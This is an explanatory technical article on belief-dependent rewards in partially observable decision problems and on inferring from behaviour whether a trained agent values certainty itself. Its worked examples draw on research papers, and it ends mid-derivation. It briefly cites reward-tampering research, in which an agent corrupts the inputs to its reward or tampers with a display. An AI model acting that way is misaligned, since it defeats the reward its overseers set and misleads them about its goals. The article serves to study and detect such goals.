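# Rewards defined over an agent's own beliefs, and how to detect them in trained agents

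## Partial observability, beliefs and inferring a reward from behaviour

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to act on sensor readings, and taking a reading usually uses time, energy or money. Suppose a trained agent keeps checking the same sensor even though every check uses a little of these. It may like what the display shows. It may want something in the world, such as making the right choice later, and the readings help with that. Or it may want to be sure, and would keep checking even if the answer affected nothing else. The checking alone doesn't show which of these goals the agent has, and someone deciding how much freedom to give it needs to know.

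Many such agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which describes a goal as a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent acts to collect as much of it as it can over time. An agent that likes the display has an observation-based reward, which depends on its current observation. An agent that wants something in the world has a state-based reward, which depends on the actual state of the world. An agent that wants to be sure has a belief-dependent reward, which depends on the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. "Like" and "want" are shorthand for whichever reward best explains the agent's choices, and don't imply that it has feelings.

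### A hidden state and a noisy sensor

The standard model of an agent that can't directly observe the state of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it using sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observation o once action a has led to s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent receives only the observation, never the state, and has to choose actions that maximise its expected total reward (often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1).

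This model does not divide actions into "sensing" and "doing". A look is an action with an informative observation function. A robot that stops to ask the way also loses time, and a robot that crashes into a wall also learns that it is in a dead end. An observer therefore cannot tell from the type of action whether the agent wants information.

The smallest useful case has two states, left and right. Each has probability 0.5 at the start, and the state never changes. Each look gives a reward of −0.05 and a reading, "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.75. The agent can stop looking at any time. In one version, it then names a side and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In another, the episode ends when it stops. This is a simpler variant of the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDPs. In that problem, a tiger waits behind one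 of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives 10. The agent can listen first, with 85% accuracy, for a reward of −1.

An agent that acted on its latest reading alone would do badly. The histories "right, right" and "left, right" end in the same reading but justify different conclusions. The agent therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states given everything it has observed and done. If the agent computes its belief properly, no further detail of its history would tell it more about the current state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

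b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Because the state in the example stays put, the sum drops out. Write b for the probability of right. After a "right" reading the update is

b′ = 0.75b / (0.75b + 0.25(1 − b))

From b = 0.5, one "right" reading gives 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, and a second gives 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9. If the first reading is "left" instead, the belief falls to 0.25, and a "right" after it brings the belief back to 0.5. Each "right" multiplies the odds on right by three and each "left" divides them by three, so the belief depends only on the starting odds and the difference between the number of "right" and "left" readings.

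These figures assume that the agent knows the sensor's accuracy. If the agent believed the sensor was 90% accurate, its belief would jump to 0.9 after one reading, and an observer who computed that belief from the true accuracy would misjudge how sure the agent was. Methods such as *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) therefore estimate an agent's internal model of the world together with its rewards and costs.

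### Planning over beliefs

Once the agent has a belief, it can treat the belief as the state. It always knows its own belief, so the problem becomes an ordinary, fully observable one over probability distributions. The reward in this new problem is the expected value of the old one:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to be rewarded for "merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent updates its belief with a correct model of the world, so the belief matches the true probabilities and ρ is the reward the agent can really expect. The agent therefore cannot increase its reward by deceiving itself. In the example, the expected reward for naming right at belief b is b, and this linear dependence on belief is characteristic of a state-based reward.

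The value of being in a given belief also depends on the agent's choice of action. The agent will name whichever side looks more likely, so a guess is worth the larger of b and 1 − b. This is 0.5 in the middle, 0.75 at a belief of 0.75, and 1 at either end, which makes the graph a V. Kaelbling and colleagues show that, over any finite number of steps, the best achievable value is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief, and that the agent tends to do worst where its belief is most spread out. An agent that cares only about the world will therefore often give up some immediate reward to become more certain, which causes most of the difficulty in telling whether an agent wants certainty for its own sake.

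One look from a belief of 0.5 raises the expected payoff of the guess from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.20 after the cost of looking. Suppose the reading is "right". A second look will give "right" again with probability 0.625, raising the belief to 0.9, and "left" with probability 0.375, returning it to 0.5. The expected payoff is still 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75, so an agent that plans only one look ahead stops rather than incur the cost again. Looking again is worthwhile if the agent plans further ahead, because it can keep looking whenever its belief returns to 0.5. Its best plan is to look until one side leads by two readings and then name that side. This takes 3.2 looks on average, is right 90% of the time, and nets 0.74, compared with 0.70 for a single look.

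The optimal policy for the tiger problem has the same form. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead grows to five. So an agent can keep checking a sensor for a long time, even when it is already fairly sure, without valuing certainty for its own sake.

### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas planning derives behaviour from a reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem for machine learning by characterising all the rewards under which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) treat separately the case where the observer sees only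 part of what the agent does and the case where the agent sees only part of the state. The agent at the sensor is an example of the second case.

The Bayesian form of IRL is the most convenient one for comparing explanations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that behaviour usually carries too little information to single out one reward, and that the honest output is a probability distribution over rewards. The analyst lists candidate rewards and gives each a prior probability. For each candidate R the analyst works out Q(b, a; R), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a at belief b and plans well afterwards. A choice model turns these values into probabilities of action:

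P(a | b, R) = exp(β Q(b, a; R)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(b, a′; R))

This is the softmax model, and β is the choice precision. Suppose looking is worth 0.20 more than not looking. An agent with β = 1 looks 55% of the time, one with β = 10 looks 88% of the time, and one with β = 50 almost always looks. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices gives the likelihood of the behaviour under R. Multiplying that likelihood by the prior, then rescaling so that the candidates' probabilities sum to 1, gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir write the formula for an agent that sees the state, but if the agent doesn't see it, the belief replaces the state in the formula. They also assume that the agent is pursuing its reward and is not exploring. An agent still in training may look at things because its learning algorithm injects exploration, and the looking would then be wrongly attributed to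 its reward.

The softmax is convenient, but it also has theoretical support. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) derives it for an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with β equal to one over the weight of the bonus. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. This is separate from the entropy of the agent's beliefs, though the two are easy to confuse in this subject. Economists derive the same formula differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that structural econometrics treats people as choosing deterministically, based on things the analyst cannot see, and uses random shocks of a suitable form to represent those things. The randomness may therefore come from the agent's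 own choices or from what the observer doesn't know.

Suppose an agent faces five fresh trials with one optional look in each, and an observer records only whether it looks. Let β = 10, and give three candidate rewards equal priors. Each look subtracts 0.05 from the agent's reward. Under "display", the agent receives 0.25 for any reading on the screen, so a look has a net value of 0.20. Under "payoff", the agent receives 1 for naming the correct side, and a look also has a net value of 0.20. Under "idle", the agent receives nothing for looking, so a look has a net value of −0.05.

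| Candidate | Net value of a look | Probability of looking | Likelihood of five looks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.530 | 0.496 |
| Payoff | 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.530 | 0.496 |
| Idle | −0.05 | 0.378 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Five looks all but eliminate "idle" and do nothing to separate the other two. Five hundred more would leave them tied.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

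The tie is an instance of a general fact about IRL. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to three causes. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. Rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount in every state, leaves optimal behaviour as it was: rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. And two rewards that really differ may recommend the same actions in the environment where the observer happens to be watching. (The point about adding a constant holds in their setting, where the agent goes on for ever. Where the agent can stop, as at the sensor, a constant payment per step is a reason to prolong the episode.)

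When many rewards fit the observed behaviour, analysts have often chosen one by criteria of their own. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, note that infinitely many rewards may satisfy their conditions, and that a reward of zero everywhere always does. They select one that has few non-zero entries and makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but the criteria reflect a preference about rewards and give no evidence about which one the agent has.

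The softmax model removes the zero reward, since an agent with nothing at stake would choose at random. It does not remove the rest. Cao and colleagues prove that even when the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities perfectly, one can choose any value function v over the states and find exactly one reward that fits:

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The result holds because a reward over n states and k actions has nk entries, while the choice probabilities, which must sum to 1 in each state, supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state. For an agent with partial observation, the "states" are beliefs, so the reward has one free number for every belief the agent can reach. An analyst could use that freedom to add a term about certainty to the reward, or remove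 one, without changing any predicted choice.

Watching the agent in more than one environment helps to identify its reward. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely set the transition probabilities needs only a few environments to recover a state-based reward up to scale and a constant. Cao and colleagues recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the example, watching which side the agent names after looking would be enough, since an agent that cares only about the display has no reason to name the side it saw. But these theorems assume that the agent sees the state and that its reward is defined on states and actions, so they do not automatically carry over to rewards on beliefs. Rawat and Rust still list inferring a reward from behaviour among the challenges that economics and machine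 learning share.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for many purposes, but it matters when the aim is to learn the reward itself. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model with 360 million parameters that other researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and a different reward that predicted the same routes would have served travellers equally well.

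### What goes into the candidate set

More data can break ties between candidate rewards but cannot add one that nobody listed. Omitting a reward in effect gives it a prior of zero, so under Bayes' rule its posterior is also zero, whatever the data. Suppose the agent in the five trials looked because it wanted to be sure, and that reward was not among the candidates. The posterior probabilities would still be 0.496, 0.496 and 0.007. They would sum to 1 and both leading candidates would fit well, so the output would give no sign that a reward was missing.

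Researchers have mostly considered rewards on states and actions. A POMDP includes a reward R(s, a), so when Choi and Kim remove it from the model and try to recover it from data, they look for a reward of that form. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) likewise builds its reward from features of states and actions. This form is convenient because the value of a fixed policy is linear in R(s, a). The requirement that the agent's policy beat the alternatives therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. Ramachandran and Amir used rewards on states alone, because the data contain little information about the value of individual actions and a more complex reward would overfit.

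Most IRL methods assume that the agent sees the full state, so they don't distinguish observations from states. An analyst who runs one of these methods on a log of an agent's inputs treats each input as the state, and so infers a reward on observations by default. The analyst also doesn't have to model the hidden world.

Even when researchers model why people gather information, they may define goals only over world states. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 people played a treasure hunt in which they could watch another player take a step for a small penalty, or move themselves for a larger one. The paper models a player's goal as a set of world states and values watching only for the later moves it saves. The model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched, about as well as one half of the participants predicted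 the other half. People watched slightly longer than the model predicted. The paper suggests that they were allowing for mistakes by the other player, which may well be right, but a mild preference for being certain would also explain the extra watching, and the model had no term for that preference.

None of these candidate sets includes a reward on the belief itself. An agent could collect such a reward by becoming nearly certain of either side, whether or not it could use the answer.

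## What a belief-dependent reward is and the forms it takes

Suppose a robot is searching three rooms for a lost object and finds the first two empty. It now knows the object is in the third room, although it hasn't seen it. A reward for knowing where the object is would already be at its maximum, while a reward for seeing the object or being in the same room as it would still have given the robot nothing.

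Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, use the example of a hidden object to show that the reward in an ordinary POMDP depends on the state and the action, not on what the agent has worked out. A designer could include the agent's history in the state, but the number of states would explode. Araya-López and colleagues instead let the reward depend on the agent's belief. Veiga and Renoux (2023), in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, a survey of 51 papers on agents that gather information, give the example of a robot tracking a person. With a state-based reward, the robot must still go to the last room to get the reward, even after ruling out the others.

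Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to something, so a properly specified problem should have a reward on states. They reply that designers often separate gathering information from using it, for example in surveillance or in exploring an unknown area, where nobody knows in advance what the findings will be good for. This gives designers a good reason to want the model, but it doesn't show whether training ever gives an agent a goal defined over its own beliefs.

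### The ρ-POMDP

The resulting model, the ρ-POMDP, keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of a POMDP and replaces R(s, a) with a reward ρ(b, a) on the belief and the action. The best total reward the agent can expect over n steps, starting from belief b, is

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(b^{a,o}) ]

where b^{a,o} is the belief after action a and observation o, and V₀ is zero. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the average value of the beliefs that the action could lead to, and then picks the action with the highest total.

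Later papers often write the reward as ρ(b, a, b′), where b′ is the new belief. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the value of an action as the average of ρ(b, a, b′) + γV(b′) over the possible new beliefs. The longer form is natural for a reward that depends on how much the agent has just learned, because measuring that requires comparing two beliefs. Averaging ρ(b, a, b′) over the possible observations gives a reward of the form ρ(b, a), so the longer form adds no new behaviour.

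### Linear and nonlinear rewards

Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, notes that a ρ-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP when ρ(b, a) is the expected value of some reward on states and actions. A reward must therefore be nonlinear in the belief to express something a state-based reward cannot.

In the noisy-sensor example, suppose the reward equals b, the probability the agent assigns to the state being right. This has the same expected value as a reward of 1 whenever the state is right, so an agent would make the same choices under either reward. Neither gives it a reason to look, because one look from 0.5 moves b to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the average is still 0.5. The average of the agent's possible next beliefs always equals its current belief, as long as it updates correctly and the state doesn't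 change.

Looking can therefore change the expected reward only if the reward is a curved function of the belief. If the function is convex (shaped like a bowl), the average reward over the next beliefs is at least as high as the current reward, so looking never lowers the expected reward, apart from any penalty for the look itself. If it is concave (shaped like an arch), looking never raises the expected reward. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that some decision problems on beliefs have optimal policies that aren't optimal for any POMDP. Others can be rewritten with rewards on states by adding actions, so a curved formula doesn't guarantee distinctive behaviour.

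### Rewards to include among the candidates

Most belief-dependent rewards start from entropy, which measures how spread out a belief is:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) ln b(s)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At a belief of 0.5 the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At 0.75 it is 0.562, at 0.9 it is 0.325, and at full certainty it is zero. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from an observation:

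I(b, a) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) H(b^{a,o})

The first look moves the agent's belief to 0.75 or 0.25. Both have the same entropy, so the agent gains 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats either way. A second look, from 0.75, gains 0.099 nats on average, although the agent loses 0.131 nats if the second reading contradicts the first.

The table gives the main candidates. In the target row, t is a fixed belief that puts 0.9 on right.

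| Reward | Formula | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.9 | Average change from the first look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | −H(b) | −0.693 | −0.562 | −0.325 | +0.131 |
| Information gain from one more look | I(b, look) | 0.131 | 0.099 | 0.049 | (already a change) |
| Largest probability | maxₛ b(s) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| Certainty threshold of 0.8 | 1 if maxₛ b(s) > 0.8, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
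| Closeness to a target belief | −Σₛ b(s) ln(b(s)/t(s)) | −0.511 | −0.092 | 0 | −0.131 |
| Staying uncertain | H(b) | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.325 | −0.131 |

**Negative entropy and information gain** use the same measure but can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the agent receives −H(b′) after every look, subtracts 0.05 for the look, and ends the episode by stopping. Every look has a negative reward, so the agent stops at once. Araya-López and colleagues add the maximum entropy so that the reward is never negative. They use base-2 logarithms; in nats, the constant here is 0.693. With that constant, every look has an expected reward of at least 0.131 − 0.05 = 0.081, and the agent never stops. The constant changes the agent's behaviour because the agent controls how long the episode lasts.

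Information gain avoids this problem. Without discounting, the gains along any sequence of readings add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so the agent can't collect more reward by staying sure for longer. With a penalty of 0.05 per reading, an agent rewarded only for information gain does best to continue until one side leads by three readings. This takes 5.6 readings on average, compared with 3.2 for an agent rewarded only for naming the correct side.

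**The largest probability** in the belief is also the expected payoff of guessing the more likely side, so the second look doesn't change it on average. This makes it especially easy to confuse with a state-based reward. Another common choice is the belief's distance from the uniform belief. With two states, this equals the largest probability up to scale and a constant.

Some of these measures, such as entropy and the largest probability, always rank beliefs by certainty in the same order when there are two states, but can rank them differently when there are three or more. For example, the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0) has lower entropy than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), 0.693 against 0.950, but the second belief has the larger top probability.

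**A certainty threshold** gives the agent no reward until it is sure enough. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, use one for a museum monitor that must locate a visitor with a specified certainty. In the two-state example with a threshold of 0.8, one look from a belief of 0.5 is never enough, so an agent that plans one look ahead expects no reward from looking. Two looks are enough with probability 0.625. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues (2018), in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*, smooth the jump into an S-shaped curve, σ(k(maxₛ b(s) − c)), where σ is the logistic function, c is the threshold and k sets the steepness. With c = 0.8 and k = 20, the reward is 0.002 at a belief of 0.5, 0.269 at 0.75 and 0.881 at 0.9. A designer can also impose a condition on beliefs as a constraint. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically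 Compliant Agents* (2026) aims to train agents that satisfy such constraints.

**Closeness to a target belief** discourages looking, even when the target is near certainty. The formula in the table is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Expanding the logarithm gives H(b) + Σₛ b(s) ln t(s), the entropy plus a linear term. The linear term is an ordinary state-based reward, and the entropy term makes each look reduce the expected reward by exactly its information gain. The reward is highest when the agent is nearly sure of right, but a look from 0.5 is as likely to move its belief towards left as towards right, and the reward on the left side is much lower (−1.191 at a belief of 0.25).

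**Rewards for staying uncertain** are useful when having certain knowledge could cause harm. Fehr and colleagues mention a system that collects data about patients while discarding information that could identify them. Thomas and colleagues built a test in which an agent moves around a circular corridor with one coloured cell and declares itself either "found" or "lost". While "found", it receives more reward the more certain it is of its position. While "lost", it receives three times the entropy of its belief. Its best plan is to declare itself lost and move around until it is uncertain of its position. This takes several moves, so an agent planning three steps ahead scored higher (61.8) than one planning a single step ahead (31.2).

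Real goals may also mix task rewards with belief-dependent ones. Veiga and Renoux write the general form as ω Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + (1 − ω) ρ(b, a), where ω sets the balance between the task and the belief. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) instead add information gain to the task reward with a weight w. They say that people usually tune both the form of ρ and its weight by hand for each task, and they derive w = 1 from expected free energy, an objective used in active inference, a theory of perception and action. With the payoffs of the running example, their formula gives a single look before a guess a net value of 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.131w, so a weight of 1 raises the value of the first look from 0.20 to 0.331. An analyst who doesn't know the weight has to estimate it and keep to one unit of entropy, because 0.131 nats is 0.189 bits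 and the same w therefore means a stronger preference when entropy is in bits.

### Computing what an agent with such a reward would do

To compare candidate rewards, the analyst needs the value of each action under each one. With two states, ten looks can produce only 21 different beliefs, so a short program can evaluate them all. Larger problems have far too many beliefs to enumerate, and whether standard software can solve them depends on the shape of the reward.

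Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ and V₀ are convex in the belief, then Vₙ is convex for every n. The value equation uses only addition, averaging and maximization, which all preserve convexity. If ρ is also piecewise linear, as the largest probability in the belief is, then so is Vₙ, and the usual POMDP solvers need only small changes.

Negative entropy is convex but curved, so exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable. "A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards" approximates the curve by taking the highest of several tangents at each belief. The tangents always lie on or below the curve. With two possible states, tangents at beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75 meet at 0.5, where they give −0.837 instead of the true value of −0.693. Adding a tangent at 0.5 removes the error at that point. The fit is worst near certainty, where the slope of the entropy becomes infinite, but the paper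 proves that the error shrinks as the tangent points become denser. It also proves that, with exact updates, an error in the reward grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ) in the final value, where γ is the discount factor.

Threshold rewards and rewards for uncertainty aren't convex. Fehr and colleagues replace convexity with Lipschitz continuity, which means that the reward can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two beliefs. They prove that the value function is then also Lipschitz over any finite number of steps, so its value at one belief limits its value at nearby beliefs. But the multiple for the value function can grow by a factor of 2γ with each step, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95 it can nearly double each time, and for any γ of 0.5 or more it has no finite limit as the horizon grows. In Molloy's October 2026 paper, the limit is finite for every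 γ below 1 and grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Entropy isn't Lipschitz, because its slope is infinite at certainty, but tangents can approximate it as closely as needed.

Molloy tried the method at γ = 0.95 on an agent moving around a nine-cell grid that wraps at the edges. The agent sees only whether its cell is black or white. One agent was rewarded for being certain of its column and another for being uncertain of it. Over 100 steps, the certainty-seeking agent's best guess of its column was correct 98.8 times on average, and the uncertainty-seeking agent's 37.2 times, close to the 33 expected from chance. An agent that moved at random was correct 83.8 times, so staying uncertain took deliberate movement, but an agent can be right about its column most of the time without trying to be. A high level of certainty is therefore weak evidence that an agent is rewarded for it.

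Thomas and colleagues sample possible futures, which lets them avoid restricting the reward's shape. One of their methods computes exact beliefs and needs only a bounded reward. The other approximates beliefs from samples, and their proof that it converges also requires the reward to be continuous. A reward with a hard threshold isn't continuous, but the second method still scored 6.6 on the museum threshold problem, compared with 1.7 for random choices. An analyst can therefore include a reward among the candidates even if it lacks a convenient shape.

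### Being certain and being right

Most of the rewards above depend only on how concentrated the belief is. These are certainty rewards, and an agent can collect them while being wrong. An accuracy reward also depends on the true state, s. Examples are the logarithmic score, ln b(s), and a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the state is left but the sensor gives three "right" readings in a row. The agent's belief in right rises to 27/28, or 0.964. Negative entropy rewards this change, rising from −0.693 to −0.154, while the logarithmic score penalizes it heavily, falling from −0.693 to ln(1/28), or −3.33.

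Before the answer is known, though, the agent can only take the average over its own belief. The average of the logarithmic score is Σₛ b(s) ln b(s), which is exactly the negative entropy. For the reward of 1 or 0, the average is the largest probability, if the agent predicts the likelier state. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, calculate how closely this second reward tracks negative entropy. After shifting the prediction reward by a constant, the gap for n possible answers is

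−H(b) − maxₛ b(s) + ln(e + n − 1)

With two possible answers, it is 0.120 at a belief of 0.5, 0.001 at 0.75, 0.088 at 0.9 and 0.313 at certainty. A designer can therefore reward correct predictions instead of certainty. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes a model that does this by giving the agent extra actions that predict the state.

The two kinds of reward differ when the agent's beliefs are badly calibrated. An agent that thinks the 75% sensor is 90% accurate moves to a belief of 0.9 after one reading. Its negative entropy is −0.325, and it expects the same logarithmic score. Its true average score is 0.75 ln 0.9 + 0.25 ln 0.1 = −0.655, hardly better than if it hadn't looked. A trainer who knows the answers would see the difference, but the agent wouldn't when choosing whether to look. An analyst can separate the two goals by behaviour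 only in a situation where the agent can become surer without evidence or has reason to distrust its own future beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that an agent always updates correctly when they argue that it can't gain by deceiving itself.

### What the belief is about

So far the belief has been about the current hidden state, such as which side is correct or which cell the agent is in. An agent may also be uncertain about how its environment works, and so have a belief over models of the environment, even if it can see the state perfectly. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) describes the standard way to plan with such a belief, which is to treat the visible state and the belief about the model as one larger state.

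Most research on curiosity is about this second kind of uncertainty. A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that encourages an agent to explore while it learns. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study bonuses equal to the information gained about θ, the unknown parameters of the environment. Before the agent acts, the expected gain is

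H[p(s′ | s, a)] − E_θ H[p(s′ | s, a, θ)]

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen next. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew θ, so the difference is the part it can remove by learning. They prove that this bonus goes to zero as the agent gathers data, under conditions that include a prior that allows for the true environment. A bonus for prediction error need not go to zero. An agent watching random static on a television will always make errors, so it may keep watching even though it has nothing to learn.

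An observation can make an agent less certain about one thing and more certain about another. Suppose the sensor in the running example has an accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.6, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The first reading raises the agent's belief in the indicated side to 0.75. It doesn't change the agent's belief about the sensor, because both kinds give "right" half the time when the side is unknown. If the second reading contradicts the first, the agent's belief about the side returns to 0.5, and the entropy of that belief rises from 0.562 to 0.693. But contradictions are more common with the worse sensor, so the entropy of the agent's belief about the sensor falls from 0.693 to 0.586. The second reading therefore counts as a loss if the agent is rewarded for certainty about the side, but as a gain if it is rewarded for certainty about the sensor.

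The two goals also differ in how long they require observation. The visitor in Thomas and colleagues' museum moves with probability 0.4 at each step, so a monitor rewarded for knowing the visitor's position has to keep checking. A monitor rewarded only for knowing how often visitors move will eventually have little left to learn.

The third possibility is certainty about the agent's own next output. For an agent choosing actions, this is measured by the entropy of its action probabilities, and for a language model, by the entropy of its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). This entropy can be low even when the agent knows nothing about the world. An agent that always answers "right" without looking has an output entropy of zero but an entropy of 0.693 about the side. An agent that is sure of the side but has two equally good buttons for reporting it may have an output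 entropy of 0.693 and an entropy of zero about the side. A model whose outputs become more predictable during training has therefore not necessarily become surer of anything else.

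## When a belief-dependent reward can be rewritten as a reward on observations or states

Some belief-dependent rewards can be replaced with a reward on observations or states that predicts the same choices, but only if the new reward depends on everything the agent has observed or the agent is given actions it didn't have before. Belief-dependent rewards would be redundant if all of them could always be replaced this way.

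### Rewards on whole histories

Call everything the agent has done and observed its history, h, and write b(h) for the belief it leads to. Every belief-dependent reward ρ then has a twin on histories:

R(h) = ρ(b(h))

A reward on beliefs can be rewritten as a reward on histories that gives the same number after every history, so both lead to the same choices. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes this point while comparing ways to stop an agent from corrupting the inputs to its reward. A belief can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a reward on histories can capture any task that a reward on beliefs can.

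The current observation is not enough to reproduce a reward for certainty. "Right, right" and "left, right" end in the same reading but leave beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5. A reward for certainty should be higher after the first sequence, but a reward based on the current observation must be the same after both. Adding up these rewards over the episode doesn't help either. If each "right" gives x and each "left" gives y, two "right" readings give 2x, two "left" readings give 2y, and one of each gives x + y. A reward for certainty would require the mixed total to be lower than the other two, but it is halfway between them.

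There is an exception when the current observation contains everything the belief depends on, as when the screen shows a running tally of readings. An observation-based reward can then match any belief-dependent one. An analyst should therefore check what is in the agent's input before ruling out an observation-based explanation.

Rewriting a belief reward as a reward on histories has two drawbacks. There are more cases to cover, since ten readings can produce 1,024 histories but only 11 beliefs. The history reward also has the agent's model of the sensor built into it, so it matches the belief reward only while that model stays fixed. For example, with a 75% accurate sensor, a reward for being more than 80% sure requires a lead of two readings. If the agent learns that the sensor is now only 60% accurate, the same reward requires a lead of four, but a table of history rewards drawn up for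 the old sensor would still reward a lead of two.

Some goals about information are already rewards on histories. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a "knowledge-seeking" agent whose utility is minus the probability it assigned in advance to its whole history, so it prefers histories it thought unlikely. This utility is formally a function of the history, but calculating it requires knowing the agent's own probabilities.

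The most serious problem for an analyst is that rewards on histories can fit almost any behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that for any deterministic policy, there is a history reward that is given only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In their example, an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward could require one step up, one step to the right and then a stop. They accept that such a reward is little use to a designer, who could program the policy directly. It is also little use to an analyst, because a candidate set of all history rewards will contain a perfect fit to any deterministic behaviour, and that fit does not predict what the agent will do next. So the containment argument is correct, but it gives no reason to drop belief-dependent rewards.

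### Rewards on states

An observation-based reward converts easily into a state-based one, as Thomas and colleagues note. For each state, the analyst replaces the reward for the reading with its average. If a "right" reading gives 0.25 and a "left" reading nothing, a look is worth 0.1875 on average when the state is right and 0.0625 when it is left. (If the agent can tamper with the display, the state has to include the display's condition.)

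A reward for certainty cannot be rewritten as a reward on states. Suppose the state is either left or right, and an agent wants to know which but has no preference between them. It prefers a belief of 0.1 or 0.9 that the state is right to a belief of 0.5. Now let a state-based reward be x when the state is right and y when it is left. The expected reward is 0.9x + 0.1y at a belief of 0.9, and 0.1x + 0.9y at a belief of 0.1. These average to 0.5x + 0.5y, which is the expected reward at 0.5, so if the expected reward is higher at 0.9 than at 0.5, it must be lower at 0.1.

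If the state is defined to include the agent's belief, on the grounds that a trained agent's memory is part of the world, then every belief-dependent reward is state-based by definition. The analyst would still need to know whether the reward depends on which side is correct or on what the agent believes about it.

### Adding predictions

The averaging argument assumes that the agent does the same thing at every belief. If the agent can choose its action based on its belief, its expected reward can be V-shaped, as it is when the agent names a side. POMDP-IR (a POMDP with information rewards) uses this. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* explains that each action in this framework pairs an ordinary action, such as looking, with a prediction of the state. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and it has no effect on the state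 or on later readings.

The agent predicts whichever state is likelier, so the expected value of this ordinary R(s, a) always equals the largest probability in the belief.

The same construction works for any convex reward made of straight pieces. Such a reward has the form

ρ(b) = max over α in Γ of Σₛ b(s) α(s)

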